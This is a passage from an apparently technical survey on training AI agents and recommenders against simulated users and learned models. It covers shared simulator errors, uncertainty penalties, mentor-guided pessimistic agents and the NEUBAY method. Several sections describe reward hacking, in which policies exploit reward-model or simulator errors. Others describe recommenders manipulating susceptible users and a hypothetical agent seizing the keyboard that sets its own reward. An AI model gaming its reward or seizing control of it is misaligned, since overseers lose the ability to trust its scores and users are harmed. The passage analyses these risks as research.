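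Checking the database instead of asking the customer doesn't remove the problem. τ-bench, much like *LOGIGEN*, counts a conversation as a success if the final records match the expected ones. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33 percent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither measure is fully reliable, since a customer can't always tell whether the right record has changed and some τ-bench tasks are faulty, but the two clearly reward different things.

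The participants were also role-playing, with no real flight to change or money to lose, and most spoke English as their main language. Real customers could be more impatient or better informed, so 63.6 percent is also an estimate of how the agent would do with them.

### Inference: why disagreement misses a shared error

The following argument is an inference from these results. Neither study tested an uncertainty penalty.

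Suppose K simulators each predict the reward for an action a. Simulator k's prediction can be written as

r̂ₖ(a) = r(a) + b(a) + eₖ(a),

where r is the reward that real people would give, b is an error that all the simulators share, and eₖ is simulator k's own error. If we subtract one prediction from another, both r and b cancel:

r̂₁(a) − r̂₂(a) = e₁(a) − e₂(a).

Disagreement therefore contains no information about b. Suppose the individual errors are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The expected squared error of the simulators' average prediction is then

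b² + σ²/K.

Adding simulators shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The guarantee from robotics requires u to be at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and u does not meet this requirement when b is large and σ is small.

In an invented example, three simulators predict how customers will rate four ways of handling a refund, from 1 to 10. For each way, the uncertainty u is the standard deviation of the three predictions.

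| Agent's behavior | Three predictions | r̂ | u | r̂ − λu at λ = 1 | Real people's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for all the details in one long message | 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Asks one short question at a time | 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Uses a phrase that mainly pleases the first simulator | 10, 8.5, 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Makes a new offer to call the customer back | 9, 7.5, 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 8 |

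Without a penalty, the agent uses the special phrase, which real people rate at 4. Once λ exceeds about 0.38, the long message ranks first instead, and real people rate it at 5. The penalty has removed the effect of an artifact found in only one simulator.

The uncertainty penalty stops helping when the simulators share an error. All three simulated customers answer a long list of questions, while many real customers would give up. The simulators overrate this long message by 3 points, but u is only 0.2. A designer could raise λ to 15 to bring the long message down to its true rating of 5, but this would also lower the rating for short questions from 7 to 4. The long message stays one point ahead of the short questions at every λ because both have the same u.

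The callback never ranks first, although people would like it best. The simulators disagree about it for reasons unrelated to real customers, so the penalty blocks helpful behavior but fails to stop a harmful mistake.

The same problem arises with manipulation. If every simulator plays a patient, independent customer, none will represent the susceptible users who reward harmful advice. Their agreement would make the effect of a manipulative answer on those users look well understood.

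### How far the errors agree

A test in *MIMESIS* is similar to the invented example. Three leading commercial models played τ-bench customers for an agent built on GPT-5.5. The agent's success rates with the three simulators ranged from 82.4 to 84.4 percent, while *MIMESIS* gives the rate with people as 63.6 percent. The rates with simulators were within 2 points of one another but about 20 points above the rate with people.

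The true shared error may be smaller than the 20-point gap. The 63.6 percent figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with an agent built on GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* took the figure from their study, part of the gap could reflect a better agent rather than easier customers. But Zhou and colleagues used the same agent with people and simulators, and still found that most general-purpose models made the tasks easier.

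When simulating users, GPT-4o changed its approach or asked for an alternative in 19.1 percent of its messages, and CoSER-8B, a model trained for role play, did so in 16.5 percent. People did so in 8.4 percent. The two simulators' rates differ by only 2.6 percentage points, but their average is 9.4 points above the human rate.

For expressions of doubt such as "maybe", the pattern is reversed. GPT-4o used them in 14.6 percent of its messages and UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, in 3.0 percent. The simulators are 11.6 points apart, but their average of 8.8 percent is close to the human rate of 7.3 percent. If a reward depended on these behaviors, a penalty on disagreement between simulators would be small for the first behavior, where the average is badly wrong, and large for expressions of doubt, where it is nearly right. Other pairs of models might give different results.

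Simulators can also underestimate the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded less often with four models specialized for user simulation or human-like behavior, including CoSER-8B and UserLM-8B, than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. *MIMESIS* similarly reports that two small Qwen models without special training lowered the agent's success rate by 14.9 and 16.0 points.

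Mixing such models with the commercial ones would bring the average closer to people's result. With the two Qwen models and the three commercial ones, the average would be about 69 percent. The models would also disagree widely, so the designer could tell that something is wrong. But if a weak simulator fails because it forgets its order number, its failure is little evidence of which of the agent's actions real customers would dislike. The penalty might then apply to good and bad actions alike.

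The USI can't show how much error the simulators share, because it measures only the size of each simulator's difference from people, not its direction. If people do something in 10 percent of their messages, a simulator that does it in 5 percent and one that does it in 20 percent both score 66.7. Two simulators with the same low score may therefore share an error or have opposite ones. To choose an ensemble, a designer would need to know the direction of each simulator's error on each task.

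The simulators in these data share some of their errors. The errors seem most alike among capable general-purpose assistants, which are also the models designers are most likely to choose. A plausible reason, offered in *MIMESIS*, is that developers train all of these models to be helpful and explicit, while a real customer may be neither. Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement across several simulators can't replace a check with people, though it can make a result less likely to depend on one model or prompt.

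### Training simulators on human conversations

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this reduced the share of polite messages from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent, and the USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Agreement on success rates also got worse. The test was small, but it suggests that instructions can easily replace one artifact with another.

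*MIMESIS*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, changes the model instead. They trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict what human users said next, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. They then added 2,155 conversations in which people recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these, the simulators learned to write a similar private thought before each message. This could help them simulate customers who are unhappy with an answer but do not say so.

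In a final stage, the simulator practiced 13 kinds of difficult behavior found in those conversations. They include judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements late, and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The reward for this practice was

(2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e scores whether the behavior appeared, p whether it came at a suitable time, n how natural it was, and c whether it fitted the facts of the task. If the first three scores are 1, a simulator gets 0.9 even when c is 0, so it can earn nearly full reward for behavior that contradicts the task.

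Language models also helped define and judge this realism. GPT-5.6 identified the difficult behaviors in the human conversations, and GPT-5.5 was the judge during reinforcement learning. If these models misidentify natural frustration, the simulator can learn the same mistake even though its training included human text.

The purpose-built simulators still matched people's success rates better than off-the-shelf models did. On τ-bench, the purpose-built simulators compared were off by at most 10.3 points and the off-the-shelf models by at least 14.9, measured against the same uncertain human figure of 63.6 percent. On a test of how closely whole conversations match human ones, the larger MIMESIS simulator scored 94.0 and the best commercial model scored 80.6.

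The researchers then froze that simulator and trained an agent against it. They trained a second agent the same way against GPT-5.5, and tested both on eight kinds of tasks with nine simulators that neither agent had encountered. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 versus 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude-Opus-5 to 4.55 with Gemini-3.8-Flash.

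A third agent also received written feedback during training. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and wrote notes on how the agent could have responded better. Training then gave more weight to the words that the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the notes. This raised the average to 31.09, again with gains for all nine test users. It also makes the agent depend more heavily on the simulator, which invents the private thoughts and may not match a real user's.

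These results, especially those from the test with GPT-5.6, are good evidence that the agents did not merely learn the habits of their training simulator. In that test, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 31.10 and the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.85, even though training with GPT-5.6's predecessor might have been expected to give the second agent an advantage.

However, all nine test users were language models. Nine wins out of nine would be strong evidence if the simulators' errors were independent, but if they share an error, they may all reward the same mistake, and testing a tenth would add little. The experiment also did not test whether an uncertainty penalty would have improved the agents further, since neither the task reward nor the coaching objective includes one.

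*MIMESIS* describes a closely related study that did include people. Suh and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with the same procedure but different simulators, then tested them with 283 participants as well as other simulators. The same design could show whether the gains from training with MIMESIS hold for real users.

### Calibrating one simulator with another

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a mathematical reason to make a simulator more accurate before training against it. Let H be the number of turns and R_max the largest reward in a turn. Let δᵢ be the average difference, at turn i, between the simulator's probabilities for the next response and a real user's, added up over all possible responses. The difference between a policy's real total reward and its simulated total then satisfies

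|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σᵢ (H − i)δᵢ,

where i runs from 0 to H − 1. An early error has a larger weight because it can change the rest of the conversation. With seven turns and a δ of 0.05 at each, the bound is 1.4 times R_max. If δ stays the same, the bound grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

That growth depends on a reward at every turn. In the experiments, the agent received a reward only at the end, for a correct answer or a well-edited document. An error can then affect only one reward, and the same reasoning gives the simpler bound R_max Σᵢ δᵢ. For the same seven turns this is 0.35, on a scale where full success is 1. An accurate simulator still matters in such tasks, but the bound grows more slowly.

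Both bounds depend on how much the simulator differs from real users, which ensemble disagreement does not measure when the models share errors. To use either bound, a designer needs responses from real users.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the simulator, on conversations about mathematics and document editing. They then froze it and trained a small Gemma model, the agent, against it. For comparison, they trained the same Gemma model against Qwen2.5-7B that had not been fine-tuned, and on fixed conversations without a simulator. The table gives averages over three runs. The editing score, BLEU, measures how many words and phrases the agent's document shares with a reference version.

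| Training of the agent | Mathematics, correct answers (%) | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversations | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Simulator without fine-tuning | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

In document editing, training against the ordinary simulator left the agent 6.1 points worse than with no extra training, while training against the fine-tuned simulator produced a small gain. In mathematics, the ordinary simulator helped, and the extra 2.2 points from fine-tuning it are within the variation between runs.

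*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* presents the fine-tuning as alignment with human behavior, but according to its appendix, the conversations used for it came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The fine-tuned simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, so its advantage is about what one would expect.

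The results show that the choice of simulator can decide whether training helps or harms, and that training is more useful when the simulator imitates the eventual user. They do not show that the method makes a simulator behave more like real people, and it could make shared errors worse. If Qwen3-235B is too patient, the smaller model learns to be too patient in the same way, and the two will agree more than before. The agent's reward was the final task score, with no deduction for uncertainty, and no real users judged the result.

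### Engagement logs and checks with people

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, from September 2026, learns its simulator from engagement logs, so the simulator starts from what people did instead of from a language model's idea of a user. This should remove some of the politeness and patience that assistants bring to the role. The logs also provide a support (the range of behavior the data covers), but models trained on the same skewed logs can share the errors that the skew causes. Because the learned model also scored the policies, neither people nor an independent simulator checked the result, so the test is weaker in this respect than the one in *MIMESIS*.

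Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same with people.

Such a check can be fairly small if the shared error is large. If the true success rate is 63.6 percent, an estimate from 100 independent conversations has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a simulator that is 20 points too optimistic. Detecting an error of 3 points would take about a thousand conversations, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

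The designer also has to repeat the check after training. Suppose a simulator overestimates the original agent's score by 5 points. Subtracting 5 points would be reasonable for that agent, but training favors whatever earns the most reward, which can include actions that the simulator overestimates by 20 points. The old correction would leave the score for those actions 15 points too high, and other simulators with the same error would give similarly inflated scores.

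## Asking, adapting or learning on: ways to admit new behavior

A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty avoids actions with little data, so it never collects the data that would shrink the penalty. In the four-video example, the new course scored 2 at a penalty weight of 1 while the manipulative series scored 6.5, so the policy will keep passing over the course until somebody tries it. DORL's entropy term doesn't change this, since it favors variety among videos already in the logs.

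There are several ways to try the course anyway. A person can choose some of the actions, the deployed policy can test its guesses on each user, or the company can keep training the policy after deployment.

### A cautious agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that acts cautiously by itself and hands some decisions to a mentor. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any history of actions. Each has a weight, its probability given everything the agent has seen so far.

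To choose an action, the agent takes the most probable models until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy

π_β = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν),

where ν ranges over those models and V(π, ν) is the discounted total reward of policy π if ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In words, the agent judges each policy by its worst result among the plausible models and picks the policy whose worst result is best. Raising β brings in less probable models, which can only lower the worst result.

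In an invented example, three models have weights of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. They predict values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for showing the new course, and all three predict 0.5 for the familiar lesson. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the two most probable models, whose weights sum to 0.96. The worst value for the course is then 0.7, so the agent shows it. With β = 0.97, the agent considers all three models, the worst value for the course falls to 0.1, and the agent shows the lesson.

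Unlike subtracting λu, this rule doesn't penalize an option just because the models disagree about it. If the three models predicted 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for the course, the agent would choose it at every β, but subtracting λu would lead the agent to reject it if λ were large enough.

The mentor may still choose the course even at β = 0.97. The agent keeps a second list, of policies the mentor might be following, and updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. At each step it randomly draws one world model and one mentor policy according to their probabilities, and computes X, the value of that policy in that world. It then compares X with Y + Z, where Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own plan and Z is a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the action if X exceeds Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

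In the example, Y is 0.5. Suppose the agent draws a mentor who would show the course and a world where showing it is worth 0.8. X is then 0.3 above Y, and the mentor takes over with probability 0.15. If the agent draws a mentor who would show the lesson, it acts alone. The agent therefore asks most often when the mentor might do much better than it would.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent asks the mentor falls toward zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

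Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause such an event, although the mentor might. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognize it.

The proof uses a "doom" model, which matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can count against the doom model without counting equally against the truth. If its weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent has to take it into account, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. Let w be the initial weight of the true model and cw that of the doom model. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is then at least

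1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

With w = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the bound is 0.98 for β = 0.9999 and 0.80 for β = 0.999. For β = 0.99 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A designer can in effect raise w by letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent starts. Logs from a trusted recommender might serve the same purpose.

The theorem also covers harmful sequences of familiar steps, because an event can depend on the whole history. The conservative term in the *Overcooked* study did not necessarily penalize such sequences.

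But the theorem treats good and bad events alike. Recommending the new course for the first time is also an event that has never happened, and a model that predicts disaster afterwards fits the past perfectly. A designer who can't say which events are harmful can't give models that predict disaster after harmful events more weight than models that predict it after helpful ones. So with a very high β, the mentor has to recommend the new course first. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as β does, provided a model on the list can identify those actions.

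At a more moderate β, the agent can go further by itself. They expect that a 99 percent pessimistic agent would outperform many people by using patterns that people overlook but that the evidence makes 99 percent certain. They argue this informally and offer no experiment.

The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both on the agent's lists, and that every reward the agent receives exceeds some positive minimum. A designer can arrange the minimum by counting a missed click as 0.1 instead of 0. Writing a list that is sure to contain a person's true behavior is much harder. A very large list is more likely to contain it, but makes the computation intractable. The theorems about performance also describe only the long run, and put no limit on how many questions the agent asks or how long it takes to catch up with the mentor.

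### Who the mentor would be

The mentor in this theory picks the action herself rather than approving or vetoing what the agent suggests. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who only intervenes may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never end up taking those actions herself.

On a video site, the mentor could be a human editor, and for an assistant, an experienced support worker. Such a mentor could introduce a course that no recommender has shown. But if a site makes a million recommendations a day and hands 1 percent of them to editors, who spend 30 seconds on each, the editors have 83 hours of work every day, and users have to wait for them.

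The company could use its existing recommender as the mentor at almost no cost, but that recommender can introduce only what it would have shown anyway. If it recommends the manipulative series, the series has a precedent, and the safety theorem no longer applies to it. Cohen and Hutter's argument about catastrophes requires a mentor we trust not to cause them.

The user could also act as the mentor by searching for a video instead of accepting a recommendation. She knows her tastes better than an editor does, but she can't search for a kind of course she has never heard of. Her choices will also reflect any change the system has already made to what she wants.

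Cohen and Hutter discuss a problem close to manipulation, in which an agent takes control of the source of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent's experience is consistent with the reward being whatever someone types, but also with it being the operator's satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard yields high reward in the first case and low reward in the second, so a pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously should leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter.

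The argument applies only partly to a recommender, because pessimism protects against new kinds of manipulation but not those already common in the logs. The reward could be explained as either minutes watched or benefit to the viewer. As long as the two have always gone together, a pessimistic recommender has a reason to avoid manipulation. But each time people watch the series for hours without benefit, the recommender gets a high reward that the benefit explanation did not predict. With enough of these records, that explanation becomes too improbable to affect the recommender's choices.

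Later work on mentors also focuses on avoiding disasters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) treats the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiplies the payoffs. A thousand steps that are each 99.9 percent safe therefore give only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The aim is for the agent to do nearly as well as its mentor while the rate at which it asks for help falls toward zero.

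In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. It never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. A recommender built this way would have no incentive to manipulate people into clicking, because clicks would not be its reward. However, it would aim to avoid catastrophes about as well as the mentor, not to find a better course of action.

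### NEUBAY: learning which model holds

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, average over all plausible models instead of assuming the worst case. Their method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, weighting each model by its probability. The policy has a memory, so it can try an action and adjust to the result.

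They illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The logs contain plenty of data on one, which pays out half the time, and none on the other. Predictions from an ensemble trained on these logs differ about ten times as much for the unseen machine as for the familiar one. With a large enough penalty, the policy always plays the familiar machine. Without a penalty, it briefly tries the other one and then settles on whichever seems better. The unpenalized policy does slightly worse than the penalized one when the unseen machine is bad, and much better when it is good.

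For example, suppose the familiar machine pays out 50 percent of the time, the unseen one pays out either 90 or 10 percent of the time with equal probability, and there are 100 rounds. Ten tries are nearly always enough to tell whether the unseen machine is good or bad. If it is good, the policy keeps playing it and wins about 90 times. If it is bad, the policy wins about once in the ten tries, then switches to the familiar machine and wins about 45 of the other 90 rounds, or 46 in total. The average is 68 wins, compared with 50 for always playing the familiar machine. A policy that follows a worst-case rule compares 46 with 50 and stays with the familiar machine, giving up 18 wins on average to avoid a possible loss of four.

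Ni and colleagues generalize this with a coverage ratio, which divides a model's squared error along a policy's path by its squared error on the logs. An analysis of pessimism uses the largest ratio among all the models that fit the logs, and a single far-fetched model can make this arbitrarily large. Ni and colleagues instead average over the models, which keeps the ratio bounded. For skewed logs like those in the slot-machine example, they prove that the averaging policy beats the pessimistic one by a definite margin. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

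NEUBAY trains 100 neural networks on the logs and treats each as one possible world. For each rollout, it picks one network at random and keeps it until the end, so a policy can learn from early results which world it is in and choose later actions to suit it. MOPO switches networks at every step, so early results help little in predicting the rest of the rollout.

### How long rollouts limit overestimation

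Without a penalty, something else has to stop the policy from chasing overestimates. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts. After H steps, the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards and estimates the value of everything that comes later:

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴQ.

The last term, Q, is the most likely to be too high, because the algorithm often has to estimate it for actions that the logs don't contain. If Q is off by ε, and the error from each learning step is at most δⱼ, the total error is at most

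Σⱼ γʲδⱼ + γᴴε,

where j runs from 0 to H − 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 100, the last term is 95 after five steps but only 7.6 after 256.

The model's errors build up over long rollouts, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the logs. Unlike MOReL, it adds no penalty when it stops, and it uses Q to estimate the remaining reward. NEUBAY also normalizes the values inside each network to keep predictions from growing out of control.

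Stricter cutoffs made the results much worse. On 12 D4RL datasets of simulated runners and walkers, NEUBAY scored 80.1 with the usual cutoff but 22.5 when rollouts ended at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the logged data. The shorter rollouts relied more on Q's estimates, which rose far above what the policies achieved.

The error bound limits the gap between the algorithm's estimate and the policy's value in the learned model, not in reality. If all 100 networks wrongly predict that people will watch a three-hour recording to the end, a long rollout will reproduce that mistake. The method therefore controls only some kinds of model exploitation. Like the penalty, it still depends on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong.

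### Results by coverage

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robotics and grouped them by how good and how varied the logged behavior was.

| Logs | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL running and walking tasks, a little below the best pessimistic method's 83.6. It set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. In mazes, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that uses a learned model. The researchers chose two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the true environment, as their competitors do.

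The weak results on narrow datasets matter most for recommenders, because their logs also tend to be narrow. On one narrow dataset, collected from a single partly trained hopper policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2, and adding a suitable penalty raised the score to 105.8. The best penalty weight differed between datasets, and on some narrow ones a penalty didn't help.

The next table shows how NEUBAY performed with an added penalty or without its memory. The penalty is λ times the disagreement, divided by the average disagreement in the logs. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

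| Tasks | NEUBAY | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runners and walkers, D4RL (12) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Runners and walkers, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Robot arm (3) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

A large penalty lowered the average on every group of tasks. The comparison somewhat favors NEUBAY, because the researchers had tuned its other settings without a penalty and did not retune them after adding one.

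The scores in the column without memory are more surprising, because a policy that sees only the current state can't use earlier results to work out which model holds. It still did nearly as well as the policy with memory on one set of runners and walkers, and slightly better on the other. Most of NEUBAY's success on those tasks must come from something else, probably the long rollouts. Memory was essential in the mazes, where the method is far behind its competitors. So there is good evidence that a policy can do without an explicit penalty, but much weaker evidence that learning at test time is the reason.

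### Testing guesses on people

When NEUBAY tries an unfamiliar action on a simulated robot, the worst result is a low score. The same method would run small experiments on people if it were applied to them. In the slot-machine example, the ten tries would be ten recommendations to a real person, and nine would waste her time if the new kind of video was bad.

The bad trials might also drive her away. The total in the bad case would then fall from 46 to about 1, and the average from 68 to about 45, which is below the 50 from never running the test. A policy trained in a model that includes this risk would not run the test. But if the logs come from a recommender that never recommended anything unusual, they contain no examples of people leaving for this reason.

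NEUBAY's policy also starts every episode with an empty memory, and its networks don't change after training. If an episode is one user's session, the policy repeats its experiments on each new user. That makes sense for tastes that differ between people, such as whether they like opera. But if a course bores nearly everyone, a million users would go through ten million trials in total, when testing it on a few dozen users could have shown that. To avoid this, the company would have to retrain the models as results came in.

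Ni and colleagues assume that one true but unknown model applies throughout an episode. But a person can change during the episode, partly because of the policy's recommendations. After several recommendations about conspiracy theories, for example, she may respond differently than she did when the policy started learning about her.

Learning about the individual can also make manipulation more effective. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned through conversation which users were susceptible. Maximizing average reward encourages this, because a policy can get more reward from susceptible users once it has identified them. The penalty would protect these users temporarily, while data on them is scarce, and dropping it removes even that protection.

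A recommender can test the new course fairly harmlessly by offering it with a description and letting the user decline. Encouraging someone to drink to see how she rates the answer could harm her, but NEUBAY's objective distinguishes the two tests only by their expected reward. A designer would have to limit the tests to an approved list and tell users about them. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings that allow adaptation during use, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

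### Learning on after a cautious start

A company can also start with a cautious policy and relax it as responses come in. Suppose the uncertainty about the new course falls as 6/√n after n people have tried it. With λ = 1, the course's penalized score is 8 − 6/√n, which passes the series' 6.5 at n = 17. If 17 people try the three-hour recording instead, the company learns that they close it after a minute. New responses can therefore let in a helpful new option and expose a simulator artifact, but they don't help with the series, which people do watch.

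This plan assumes that a cautious policy is a safe place to start. Sahoo and colleagues, whose experiment on conservative training appears in the discussion of preference shifts, argue that it can be an unsafe one.

The researchers trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-14B with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), using pairs of answers in which one was preferred. DPO has a parameter, also called β, that sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. They used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on grade-school math problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models as the reward for each answer. These reward models had been trained on general preference data and stayed fixed. The researchers also checked how many answers were correct, but did not use this in training.

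They call the difference between apparent and real progress the Goodhart gap, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target:

G(t) = R(t)/|R(0)| − A(t)/|A(0)|.

R(t) is the average score from the reward models at step t, and A(t) is the share of correct answers. If the score rises from 2 to 3 while accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent, the gap is 3/2 − 72/80 = 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Sahoo and colleagues measure total damage by adding up the gap over the whole run, counting only the steps where it is positive. The damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

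They attribute this to conservative training, which narrows the range of answers the model gives. The narrower range falls in a region where the reward models disagree, so their average score is unreliable there, and further training quickly exploits the unreliable scores.

### How strong the evidence is

The measurements support one part of this chain, since disagreement between the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09. But the variety of answers, measured by entropy, was almost the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative version became very slightly more varied during the later training. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other versions, although poorer overlap is still given as the reason in the discussion of the results.

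The theory has a similar problem. Sahoo and colleagues state that a larger β lowers the entropy, but the derivation in their appendix implies that it raises the entropy. An increase makes sense, because a larger β keeps the model closer to its varied original behavior, so it concentrates less on the preferred answers.

The Goodhart gap is hard to interpret. It was negative most of the time, which means that accuracy, relative to its starting value, was ahead of the reward. For the least conservative version it fell as low as minus three million, which requires a starting value of almost zero. A likely explanation is that the first measurement found no correct answers, so the formula divided later accuracy by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. An accuracy of 36 percent would then give roughly minus three million. Because the damage measure ignores negative gaps, this version's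 total may be low partly because of how the gap is calculated.

The statistical analysis adds little evidence. The damage rises with β across all three settings, but three settings are too few to justify the reported p-value of below 0.05. The results have no error bars, although the researchers recommend that others report the standard error over at least three runs. They also derive a recommended β of 1.08 from a three-parameter curve fitted to the three results, and acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction.

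The design also changes two things at once, since β controls how close later training keeps the model to its starting point. A cleaner test would keep that constraint the same for all versions, repeat each run several times and report reward and accuracy separately.

This workshop paper covers mathematics problems, and its learned reward model scores answers without predicting how any user would respond, so it is weak evidence that caution makes a recommender or an assistant more dangerous later. The idea is still worth testing, because a company might well assume that a policy that was cautious in offline training will stay cautious when it starts learning again.

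The "online" training in this experiment also used no new human data. Unlike a user model that keeps learning from real clicks, the fixed reward models could not correct their mistakes. With real users, exploitation of model errors might shrink over time even after a conservative start, while manipulation would become better supported by data.

### What people have to contribute

| Approach | Who takes part | What they contribute |
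|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor | Editors, support workers or other trusted people | Decisions in place of the agent's, often at first and then less |
| Adapting to each user | Every user | Responses to trials, again for each person |
| Learning on with a fixed reward model | People who compared answers beforehand | Judgments collected once |
| Learning on from new responses | The users who get the new behavior | Responses for as long as the system learns |

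A mentor asks the least of users, since she makes the decisions and they can ignore a bad recommendation. She is also the only option in the table who can reject an action because it would harm someone, whatever its effect on clicks. She can do this only if she knows enough about the user and the company lets her choose the less profitable video.

Adapting and learning on depend on users' responses, so they require the most users when the relevant people are rare. If 2 percent of users are susceptible to some form of manipulation and the company doesn't know who they are, collecting 17 responses from them takes about 850 users. Clicks and ratings from those 17 people would show what they respond to, but the company would have to ask them again later to learn whether it was good for them.
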